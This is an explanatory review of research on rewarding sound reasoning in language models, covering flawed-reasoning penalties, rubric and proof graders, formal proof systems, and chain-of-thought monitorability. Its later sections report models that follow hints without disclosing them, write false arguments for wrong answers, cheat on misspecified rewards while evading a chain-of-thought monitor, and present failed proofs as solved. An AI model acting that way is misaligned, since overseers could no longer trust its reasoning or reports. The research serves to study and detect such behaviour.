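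Two studies disagree on whether training makes the reasoning behind right answers more valid. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B and found that the share of right answers with valid reasoning rose from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its reasoning was still flawed. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that accuracy rose but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. That share should have fallen if valid reasoning had stayed much more likely to produce a right answer, so the remaining flawed chains probably succeeded about as often as the valid ones. The two experiments used different models and judges, which may explain some of the disagreement.

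### A penalty that changes sign

Ding and colleagues argue that rollouts that reach correct answers through flawed reasoning help early in training and do harm later. These rollouts are most common on problems a model seldom gets right, where they may be almost its only source of reward. When the researchers treated them as wrong answers throughout training, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up scoring well above a model trained the ordinary way on the 2024 AIME.

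Their method, FAPO, is meant to provide both benefits. It gives a sound solution +1, a wrong answer −1 and a right answer with flawed reasoning $1-\lambda$, which is 0 at the default setting of $\lambda=1$. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, which at the default setting is the share of sound solutions minus the share of wrong ones. A flawed solution therefore has a positive advantage while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and a negative advantage once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. This switch happens separately for each question, so a model can still be learning from flawed solutions to hard questions after it has stopped doing so on easy ones.

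The eight attempts at 16/64 included one sound solution, one flawed one and six wrong answers. FAPO changes the net push on each method as follows:

| Method named at the start | GRPO | FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Strike out the sixes | +1.73 | +0.90 |
| Divide top and bottom by 16 | 0 | +0.72 |
| Subtract the same number | −1.73 | −1.62 |

Training still reinforces the badly flawed solution most, but now it also reinforces the valid method. If the model later produces four sound solutions, two flawed ones that reach the right answer, and two with wrong answers, each flawed solution that reaches the right answer gets −0.30.

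The method needs a fast way to detect flaws, so Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the first error in a solution. They used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B to label the first errors in a large set of right-answer solutions, then rewarded the small model for a correct verdict and, on flawed solutions, for how close it came to the labelled error. Before this training, the small model caught 97.9% of flawed solutions in a test set, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were actually flawed. It often flagged trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. After training, it caught 91.4% of flawed solutions, and 87.5% of those it flagged were flawed. Running it added less than 20% to the method's training time.

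With Qwen2.5-32B, FAPO raised the average score on six benchmarks from 51.0% to 54.8%, including gains of 3.5 points on the 2024 AIME and 5.0 on a programming test. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on the 2024 AIME and from 10.9% to 1.7% on the 2025 AIME, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Qwen3-32B had also supplied the detector's training labels, so its ratings were not an independent check. People read 20 solutions with correct answers per benchmark from each model and found flaws in 15 of 60 without FAPO and 9 of 60 with it, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

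The tuning results only partly support the idea that flawed rollouts are useful stepping stones. On the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary training scored 32.1 and the default penalty scored 36.8. A harsher penalty, which starts discouraging flawed rollouts once there is one sound solution for every two wrong answers, scored 39.6. Discouraging flawed reasoning earlier worked better, at least for that model.

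### Marking schemes for individual problems

The miracle-steps study replaced the answer check with a score for the whole solution. For each training problem, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a rubric, a ten-point marking scheme that any valid method could satisfy. A rubric might require the solver to check that a denominator isn't zero, or to prove a pattern instead of testing a few cases. Gemini then scored many solutions against these rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter *rubric reward model* learned to reproduce the scores. During reinforcement learning, the reward was this model's score divided by ten.

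Rubrics make scoring easier by listing what to look for. On a 0-to-1 scale that combines precision and recall, the rubric model scored 0.693 at detecting false positives, compared with 0.549 for a model given only the list of error types and 0.381 for a general step scorer. Still, 17.6% of the solutions the rubric model gave full marks were false positives.

Training with this reward raised verified pass@1024 on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 62.6% and narrowed the gap between ordinary and verified scores from 31.2 to 21.3 points. Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute that rise to longer solutions, which provide more opportunities for harmless errors. These counts exclude solutions that received full marks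 from Gemini under the rubric, so they omit false positives that can't be detected with a rubric.

Human labels show a smaller improvement. To check Gemini's judgement, annotators examined solutions with correct answers from both models. They found 152 false positives among 403 solutions from the outcome-trained model and 153 among 457 from the rubric-trained one. If the samples are comparable, the share of false positives fell only from 38% to 33%. The rubric-trained model produced more valid solutions (304 compared with 251) but about as many false positives, though these may have been milder.

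### How good the judge has to be

All these results depend on a model's ability to spot bad reasoning. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability on 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. Eighteen experts labelled whether each solution's final answer was correct and whether sound reasoning led to it. A typical "lucky guess" uses the formula for a circle's circumference, $2\pi r$, to find the area of a circle of radius 2, and gets $4\pi$, which is correct.

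The researchers deliberately chose solutions that are hard to judge by having GPT-OSS-120B assess each candidate eight times and keeping only those with split verdicts. They report that 16.98% of responses were lucky guesses. This figure probably describes the difficult selection rather than ordinary model output, because the published percentages for individual judges are all consistent with the benchmark containing 429 lucky guesses, about 17% of the total.

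| Judge | Correct about the answer | Correct about answer and reasoning | Lucky guesses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8% | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 81.6% | 45.9% |

CompassVerifier was designed to compare answers, so its failure on lucky guesses is expected. GPT-OSS-120B's result is probably worse than it would be on typical solutions, because only cases on which it had contradicted itself were selected. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best judge overall, judged 88.6% of the solutions correctly.

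Even an unreliable judge can improve the reward. In the example with 42 right answers, a judge that accepted every valid chain and rejected 46% of the invalid ones would reduce the invalid share of rewarded rollouts from 57% to 42%. In the miracle-steps study, Gemini-2.5-Pro rejected 97% of the solutions that people considered false positives and 17% of those they considered valid. At those rates, the invalid share in the example would fall to about 5%.

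Wang and colleagues tested this kind of filter in reinforcement learning, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They compared a reward that required only a right answer with one that also required sound reasoning. The stricter reward raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model gained 8.3 points on the 2024 AIME but lost 9.7 on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. That loss may be peculiar to one run, because with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the model scored about as well on SuperGPQA as it did under the answer-only reward. The results show that filtering out suspect reasoning can improve accuracy, but they don't measure how much sounder the reasoning became, because all the benchmarks graded only final answers.

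Across five judges, scores on PRIME closely predicted how well the trained models did, with $R^2$ values above 0.92. But five is a small sample, and the judges that were better at assessing reasoning were mostly better at assessing answers too.

Judging errors matter even more when a benchmark allows many attempts, because a single mistaken approval can make a problem count as solved. Suppose a model produces 50 lucky guesses and no valid solution in 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly approves 5% of lucky guesses. If the judge's errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of approving at least one. Human checkers found that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrongly approved 8 of the outcome-trained model's 152 false positives but only 1 of the rubric-trained model's 153. Such errors would therefore tend to inflate the outcome-trained model's score more, making the rubric's benefit look smaller than it was.

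## Training on graded proofs

Proof contests award marks for the argument, so a right answer reached by accident earns little credit. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested leading reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Testing began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have trained on them.

### Strong on answers, weak on proofs

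Each of 11 models attempted every problem four times. The team had four judges with Olympiad experience, and two of them independently marked each solution out of seven, for a maximum total of 42. They used marking schemes the team had written after checking solutions from the contest community. The team also tried language models as markers, giving them the scheme and a verified solution. The table shows average totals for seven of the models.

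| Model | Human judges | o4-mini as marker | o3-mini as marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original version) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME but less than 5% on these Olympiad problems. Part of that drop reflects harder problems, since American students qualify for the Olympiad through contests such as the AIME. Even when their attempts failed, the models almost always presented the problem as solved. The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at Problem 2.

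The judges recorded the first serious error in each solution. Faulty logic was the most common kind, and o3-mini often dismissed a crucial step as trivial. Most models handled algebra and arithmetic well. Some of their other habits look like products of training on final answers. They tested a few small cases and concluded that the pattern always held, which is often enough to find a numerical answer but not to prove it. On Problem 5, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number meets the condition, then gave "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that expects a single boxed answer, though they did not test this by training a model differently.

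The automatic markers gave scores that were too high to serve as a reward. Even o4-mini, the best of them, overrated OpenAI's four models by an average of 8.5 points and the other seven by 2.8. Rewarding whole proofs required a stricter check, and two approaches have since produced strong results.

### AlphaProof: a program checks every inference

In *formal proof*, the prover writes in a language that a computer can check. A proof in Lean, the system most AI researchers use, starts from a precisely stated theorem. The prover applies commands called *tactics*, each of which changes what remains to be shown, and a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. A proof that reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes would fail. The prover would need a theorem that allows it to cancel shared digits, which nobody can prove because the rule is false in general.

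Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns to prove theorems in Lean. Its network has 3 billion parameters. DeepMind pretrained it on code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The reinforcement learning then repeats a loop:

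1. A version of Gemini translates about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with several translations of each problem. DeepMind reruns this step as the translator improves.
2. A scheduler picks a statement, with preference for new ones and those the system solves only sometimes, and asks for either a proof or a disproof.
3. The network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and concentrates on the promising branches.
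4. If the search succeeds, the network trains on each tactic in the proof and on the number of steps that remained. The system discards failed attempts.

This is close to the filtering in STaR, except that the filter checks every step instead of the final answer. A clumsy habit can still spread if it often appears in successful proofs, but the filter rejects any invalid inference. The system also subtracts one point per tactic, which favours short proofs. When a proof splits into parts, only the longest part counts, so branches of three and seven tactics lose seven points in total.

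For hard problems, AlphaProof can continue training after it is given the problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof runs its training loop on them. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips and 43.7% with 12 hours. It solved 58.3% with problem-specific training that used 500 chip-days per problem.

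At the 2024 IMO it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of this training on each. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean can check that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody meant. For example, Lean by default treats plain numerals as whole numbers and rounds division down, so a user who types "16/64 = 1/4" without asking for fractions has written 0 = 0. Lean will accept a proof of that statement, and also of "16/64 = 1/5", because both sides of that equation round down to 0 as well.

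AlphaProof's translator correctly translated only 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems into Lean on a single try, with 81.3% accuracy in algebra and 33.3% in combinatorics. These errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement to prove or disprove. They would have mattered a great deal if DeepMind had relied on such translations to claim that the original problems were solved, but for the 2024 contest, experts wrote the Lean statements by hand.

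Experts make such mistakes as well. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the statements of 50 recent theorems from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed each one. They then audited the statements with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found mistakes in 11. In seven other papers, the audits found that the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, has needed 511 corrections of this kind. Mistakes that make a statement too easy are worse for training than those that make it false, because they reward a prover for proving the wrong thing rather than just wasting its time.

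Much of mathematics also remains hard to state formally. Browning and colleagues started from 207 papers and formalized none of the 74 whose statements they rated hardest, because Mathlib lacks many of the necessary definitions. Theorems that do have formal statements are being proved quickly. By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a trained grader for written proofs

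Proofs in ordinary language can cover any subject, but they need a grader. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs and then used it to train a prover. They used GRPO to train both models.

A model wrote proofs for 17,503 contest problems, and experts scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof got 0. A grader model learned to list a proof's faults and then give it a score $s'$. Its reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score.

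A grader can earn that reward in full by giving a bad proof 0, even if the fault it describes does not exist. The researchers therefore had experts score the grader's critiques and trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores were no less accurate. Because the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this measurement, part of the rise may come from the grader learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than describing faults more accurately.

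The prover writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. If $s$ is now the grader's score, $s'$ the prover's own score and $m$ the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment, a reply in the right format earns

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

The table shows the most each combination can earn, which happens when $m=1$.

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Maximum reward |
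|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover scores higher for admitting a fatal flaw than for hiding it, and higher still for repairing it. The models in the 2025 Olympiad test had shown little sign of such an incentive. But the self-score is not a calibrated probability. Suppose a prover expects the grader to give 1 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. It would average 0.6 for accuracy by claiming 1, but only 0.5 by claiming 0.5, so it scores higher by overstating its confidence.

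As the prover improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples. Shao and colleagues had the grader write many critiques of each new proof and had the meta-verifier vote on each critique that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the critiques with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it upheld no faults, the proof received 1. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

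On the hardest contest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts then marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof. These results show that the whole method works on contest problems, but not how much the graded proofs contributed, because the system was compared with other companies' models rather than with the same model trained on answers.

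### Shared blind spots and bad reasons

Passing 64 checks would be strong evidence for a proof if the checks were independent. Even if each missed a flaw half the time, all 64 would miss it only about once in 18 quintillion cases. But the same model wrote the proofs and all the critiques, so if it can't recognize a certain kind of gap, more checks won't help. Automatic labelling could make this worse, because a proof with such a gap would get a score of 1 and train the next grader to approve the gap.

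Mathematicians who work with AI have run into the same problem. The proof in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) was developed mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Several AI agents searched it for errors, and a collaborator ran two further audits with Claude Opus 5. The paper treats agreement among these AI checks as a reason for further checking, not as proof.

Graders can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, as DeepSeek's researchers had feared. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models rarely reached a correct answer on MATH-500 through invalid reasoning, but when they had to choose the better of two replies, they often chose correctly and gave a flawed critique. The difference makes sense because random guessing picks the better reply half the time. The study counts a critique as good if it resembles a human's, so some of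 the "flawed" critiques may make a fair point that the human missed.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training can widen this gap. When they trained graders only for correct verdicts, the graders' reasons agreed less with those of human judges, a measure they call *rationale consistency*. Tracking only the accuracy of the verdicts would not have revealed this decline.

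### From Olympiads to open problems

Contest results had changed by the summer of 2025. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July announcement that a version of Gemini had "officially" reached the gold-medal standard at that year's IMO. The contest's coordinators had marked its solutions. OpenAI claimed gold-level performance on the same problems, based on solutions marked by three former medallists. The Olympiad scores from the spring therefore show only how models performed at the time.

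Open research problems are a harder test because they have no marking scheme. In February 2026, mathematicians released ten research-level problems under the name First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) estimated that the company's model had solved at least five. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recounts that OpenAI at first thought another attempt was probably correct, but reconsidered after criticism from experts.

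In August OpenAI combined written and formal proof for *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. AlphaProof had searched for proofs in Lean from the start. The newer method lets a model explore in ordinary mathematical language and leaves the strict check until the end.

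OpenAI's next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. For results with a Lean proof, the remaining questions are mainly whether the formal statement matches the claim and whether the result matters.

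Readers have to judge manuscripts without formal proofs by ordinary means. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who co-authored the *Annals* dataset, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a formal proof.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae's late-November report credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The Infobae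 report also quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A small number of early withdrawals is weak evidence that few errors remain, since some experts can't follow the manuscripts at all. The error rate also depends on how results are selected for publication. The real rates are unknown, but as an illustration, suppose a model writes proofs for 4,000 problems and 10% are correct. An informal check that passes 95% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones would pass 380 correct proofs and 180 wrong ones. About a third of the published results would then be wrong, even though the check is right 95% of the time.

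The release is strong evidence that models can now produce original proofs, at least where Lean has checked them and the statements are right. It is weaker evidence about training. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's name or prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of its ability came from training on graded proofs.

### Questions with no answer key and no proof

Most questions that people ask have no final answer to check and no argument that Lean could verify. For these, developers can use rubrics like those that helped to catch false positives in mathematics. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and a judge model gives the reply a mark $c_k$ between 0 and 1 on it, the reward is

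$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the question is whether a town should replace a roundabout with traffic lights. The rubric might give three points for accident figures, two for costs, two for the effect on pedestrians and one for a clear recommendation. A reply that omits only the costs earns 6/8, or 0.75. If the judge checks only that accident figures are present, a complete reply with invented figures earns 1. Training on this reward would favour inventing figures over honestly leaving them out.

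Wang, Liu and colleagues tested a partial remedy for this problem. They trained graders on a combined signal that rewarded both the right verdict and agreement with human reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a model makes critiques comparable by rewriting each one as a list of specific faults, omitting vague remarks such as "overall poor". The list works much like a rubric, but it comes from a critique of an actual reply rather than from criteria written in advance.

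The trained graders scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82% on JudgeBench, two tests of choosing the better reply, and beat graders trained on verdicts alone by an average of 5%. The researchers then used the grader to supply rewards for training another model, and they report a 7% improvement on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2. A language model also judges that benchmark, so the gain may partly reflect preferences it shares with the grader.

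The success in mathematics should carry over best to questions where people can tell whether a criticism is correct. DeepSeek's meta-verifier works because confirming a fault in a proof is easier than finding one, and experts mostly agree on what counts as a fault. Parts of medicine, law and engineering are similar. A judge with access to the town's accident records could catch the invented figures. But whether pedestrians' convenience should outweigh drivers' time depends on people's priorities. On questions like that, a grader that matches human reasons has learned only what its human judges tend to prefer.

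## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

People often read a chain of thought to learn why a model gave its answer, or to catch a model that is cheating. The text is a good guide to these things only if the answer depended on it, whereas a reader can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Under an outcome reward, a rollout in which the explanation had no effect on the answer scores as highly as one in which the model needed every line.

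### Cutting the reasoning short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, introduced two measures to tell these cases apart. The first, *causal importance*, is how much the probability of the model's answer shifts as the researchers cut its reasoning short. They stop the chain after each token and make the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability it then gives to its eventual answer after $k$ tokens of reasoning, and $p_T$ the probability after the whole chain. The measure averages the distance between the two:

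$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T),\qquad \text{JS}(p,q)=H\!\Big(\frac{p+q}{2}\Big)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

Here $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of an event with probability $p$. The distance is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and, with base-2 logarithms, reaches 1 when one probability is 0 and the other is 1. The table gives invented figures for two models reducing 84/126 to 2/3, with four cuts instead of one per token.

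| How the model gets 2/3 | After a quarter | After half | After three quarters | After the whole chain | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works it out while writing | 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.30 |
| Has it before writing | 85% | 88% | 90% | 90% | 0.001 |

A score can be low even when the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer. If the decisive step comes in the first tenth of the chain and the rest is checking, the answer's probability might jump from 10% to 90% early on and then stay there. The score would be only about 0.05.

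The second measure, *sufficiency*, is whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise. "Find the greatest common divisor and divide both numbers by it" should score 0, because GPT-4o-mini can't simplify 84/126 without seeing the fraction. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing.

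### Higher accuracy with idle reasoning

In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-following model with no earlier training with verifiable rewards. They used GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles such as rotating a grid of numbers, solving a small sudoku or answering a geometry question, with 20,000 training examples per task.

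Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a task about transforming matrices, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number-placing puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

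Credit assignment helps explain why this can happen. If the model will give the right answer whatever reasoning it writes first, no token of that reasoning changes the chance of success, so the reward doesn't consistently favor any particular reasoning. Training can still adjust the weights to make the right answer more probable immediately after the question.

Yu and colleagues tested this by training the same model to answer without written reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason finished 5.3 percentage points behind the direct-answer model on average. Where either measure stayed high, it finished 18 points ahead. The comparison also addresses the concern about early decisive steps, since removing the low-scoring chains should have reduced accuracy if they had contained such steps.

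Large gains in accuracy usually came with better reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and sufficiency fell on 63% of the others. When the starting model's reasoning on a task was informative, the trained model's reasoning tended to be informative too.

### Two remedies and their costs

Yu and colleagues first tried showing the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, used OpenAI's o3-mini to write worked solutions, and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning without the final answers. Without these examples, causal importance ended near 0.05, sufficiency below 0.1 and accuracy around 30%. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65. Using 512 raised sufficiency to about 0.75 but added little causal importance. Runs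 with more examples generally finished at 50% to 63% accuracy. The drawback is that this method requires a stronger model or a person who can already explain the task well.

The other remedy adds one of the two measures to the outcome reward. Training on either measure generally raised the other as well, and final accuracy stayed about the same. This remedy needs no expert solutions, but rewarding sufficiency requires calls to an outside model for every rollout. Yu and colleagues halved the rollouts per question to save money and still could not afford to repeat the sufficiency runs. Accuracy rose more slowly at first with the causal-importance reward. Both rewards led to less varied wording than fine-tuning did, and neither reliably helped on tasks the model almost never solved.

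A reward for sufficiency might just teach the model to copy the question into its reasoning. To check, the researchers deleted restatements of the question before scoring, and the gains persisted.

Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, and some published examples are nonsense. In a puzzle about swapping digits to make a binary string alternate, the model trained for causal importance filled two lists with unexplained numbers and read off 557 as the number of swaps. The model trained for sufficiency counted ten swaps for each of two patterns, then concluded that the minimum was −1 because the two counts were equal.

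### When training makes reasoning more informative

The same training worked better on the hard Level 5 problems from MATH. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. However, the paper's example of an improved chain reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning. The problem asks for the area between $y=|x|$ and $y=3-|x|$, which is a square of area 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area but lies mostly outside the region.

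Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found broader improvements with a different measure. *Monitorability* is how well one model, the monitor, can detect something about another model's behaviour by reading that model's reasoning. In most of their tests, the researchers inserted a hint into a question and checked whether the monitor could tell if the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, calls this score g-mean². Catching 70% and clearing 80% gives 0.56, while flagging everything gives 0.

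Xiong and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on several kinds of data. The table shows how much monitorability rose, averaged over both models and some of the tests.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
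| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps. Still, the kind of training data clearly mattered. Adding a final stage of instruction-following tasks, in which the model must satisfy explicit constraints, raised Qwen3-4B's peak score from 0.54 to 0.64. But on several kinds of test, monitorability fell as accuracy rose.

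It is less clear that the answers came to depend more on the reasoning. In models with higher monitorability, more attention went to the question, and attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to be lower. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could score well by mentioning the hint without using its reasoning to reach the answer. A separate test partly allays this concern. They altered the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it. The results agreed closely with monitorability on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the smaller model.

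Differences between the starting models explain some of the disagreement with Yu and colleagues. Both of Xiong's models had already learned to write long chains of thought, so training could build on reasoning that was informative from the start. Yu's model had not learned to do this, and it trained on one narrow puzzle at a time, often one it could learn to answer directly. Fine-tuning Yu's model on expert reasoning made the set-up more like Xiong's, and the results became more similar.

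Yu and colleagues saw reasoning improve on hard mathematics, while Xiong and colleagues found that training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on hard problems gave a final monitorability of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. These results may not conflict, because a problem can be hard either because it takes written work or because the model seldom solves it. Reasoning can contribute more when a problem takes written work, but a model that seldom succeeds gets few rewards to learn from. The best conditions are probably problems that the model can't answer immediately but can often solve in writing. Xiong and colleagues attribute their poor result to scarce rewards, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the model had solved their "hard" problems in one to eight of 16 attempts before training.

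### Influences that go unmentioned

The hint test comes from earlier work, and Anthropic published its best-known version in April 2025. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model used the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned doing so. Claude's did 25% of the time and R1's 39%. When the hint came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

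Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming, with rewards for correct results. The researchers expected a model that relied more on its reasoning to disclose more. Disclosure rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 41% on GPQA, a harder science test. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training.

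In another experiment, the model was rewarded for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings it mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer.

A model can easily follow a hint without writing anything down, so these results are weak evidence about tasks that need long reasoning. A response to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a post about the experiment, makes this objection and argues that following a hint takes minimal unwritten reasoning. Anthropic also acknowledges that harder tasks might force a model to reveal what it is doing. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recommends in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning. A scratchpad can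 contain the plan for complicated cheating even if it omits many of the influences on the model.

More recent work has tested models that learn to cheat without a hint in the question. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gave three open models ordinary instructions but rewarded them for violating them. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two equally good replies and received a higher reward for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. The third rewarded programs that passed some tests but not all.

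The models cheated in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained with the correct reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, given the instructions and the chain of thought but not the final output, flagged only 18% of the rollouts that cheated. Some models reasoned about how to stay within the length limit, then wrote answers three times longer than it. Counting the words in the answer would have caught this, but many kinds of cheating can't be detected so simply.

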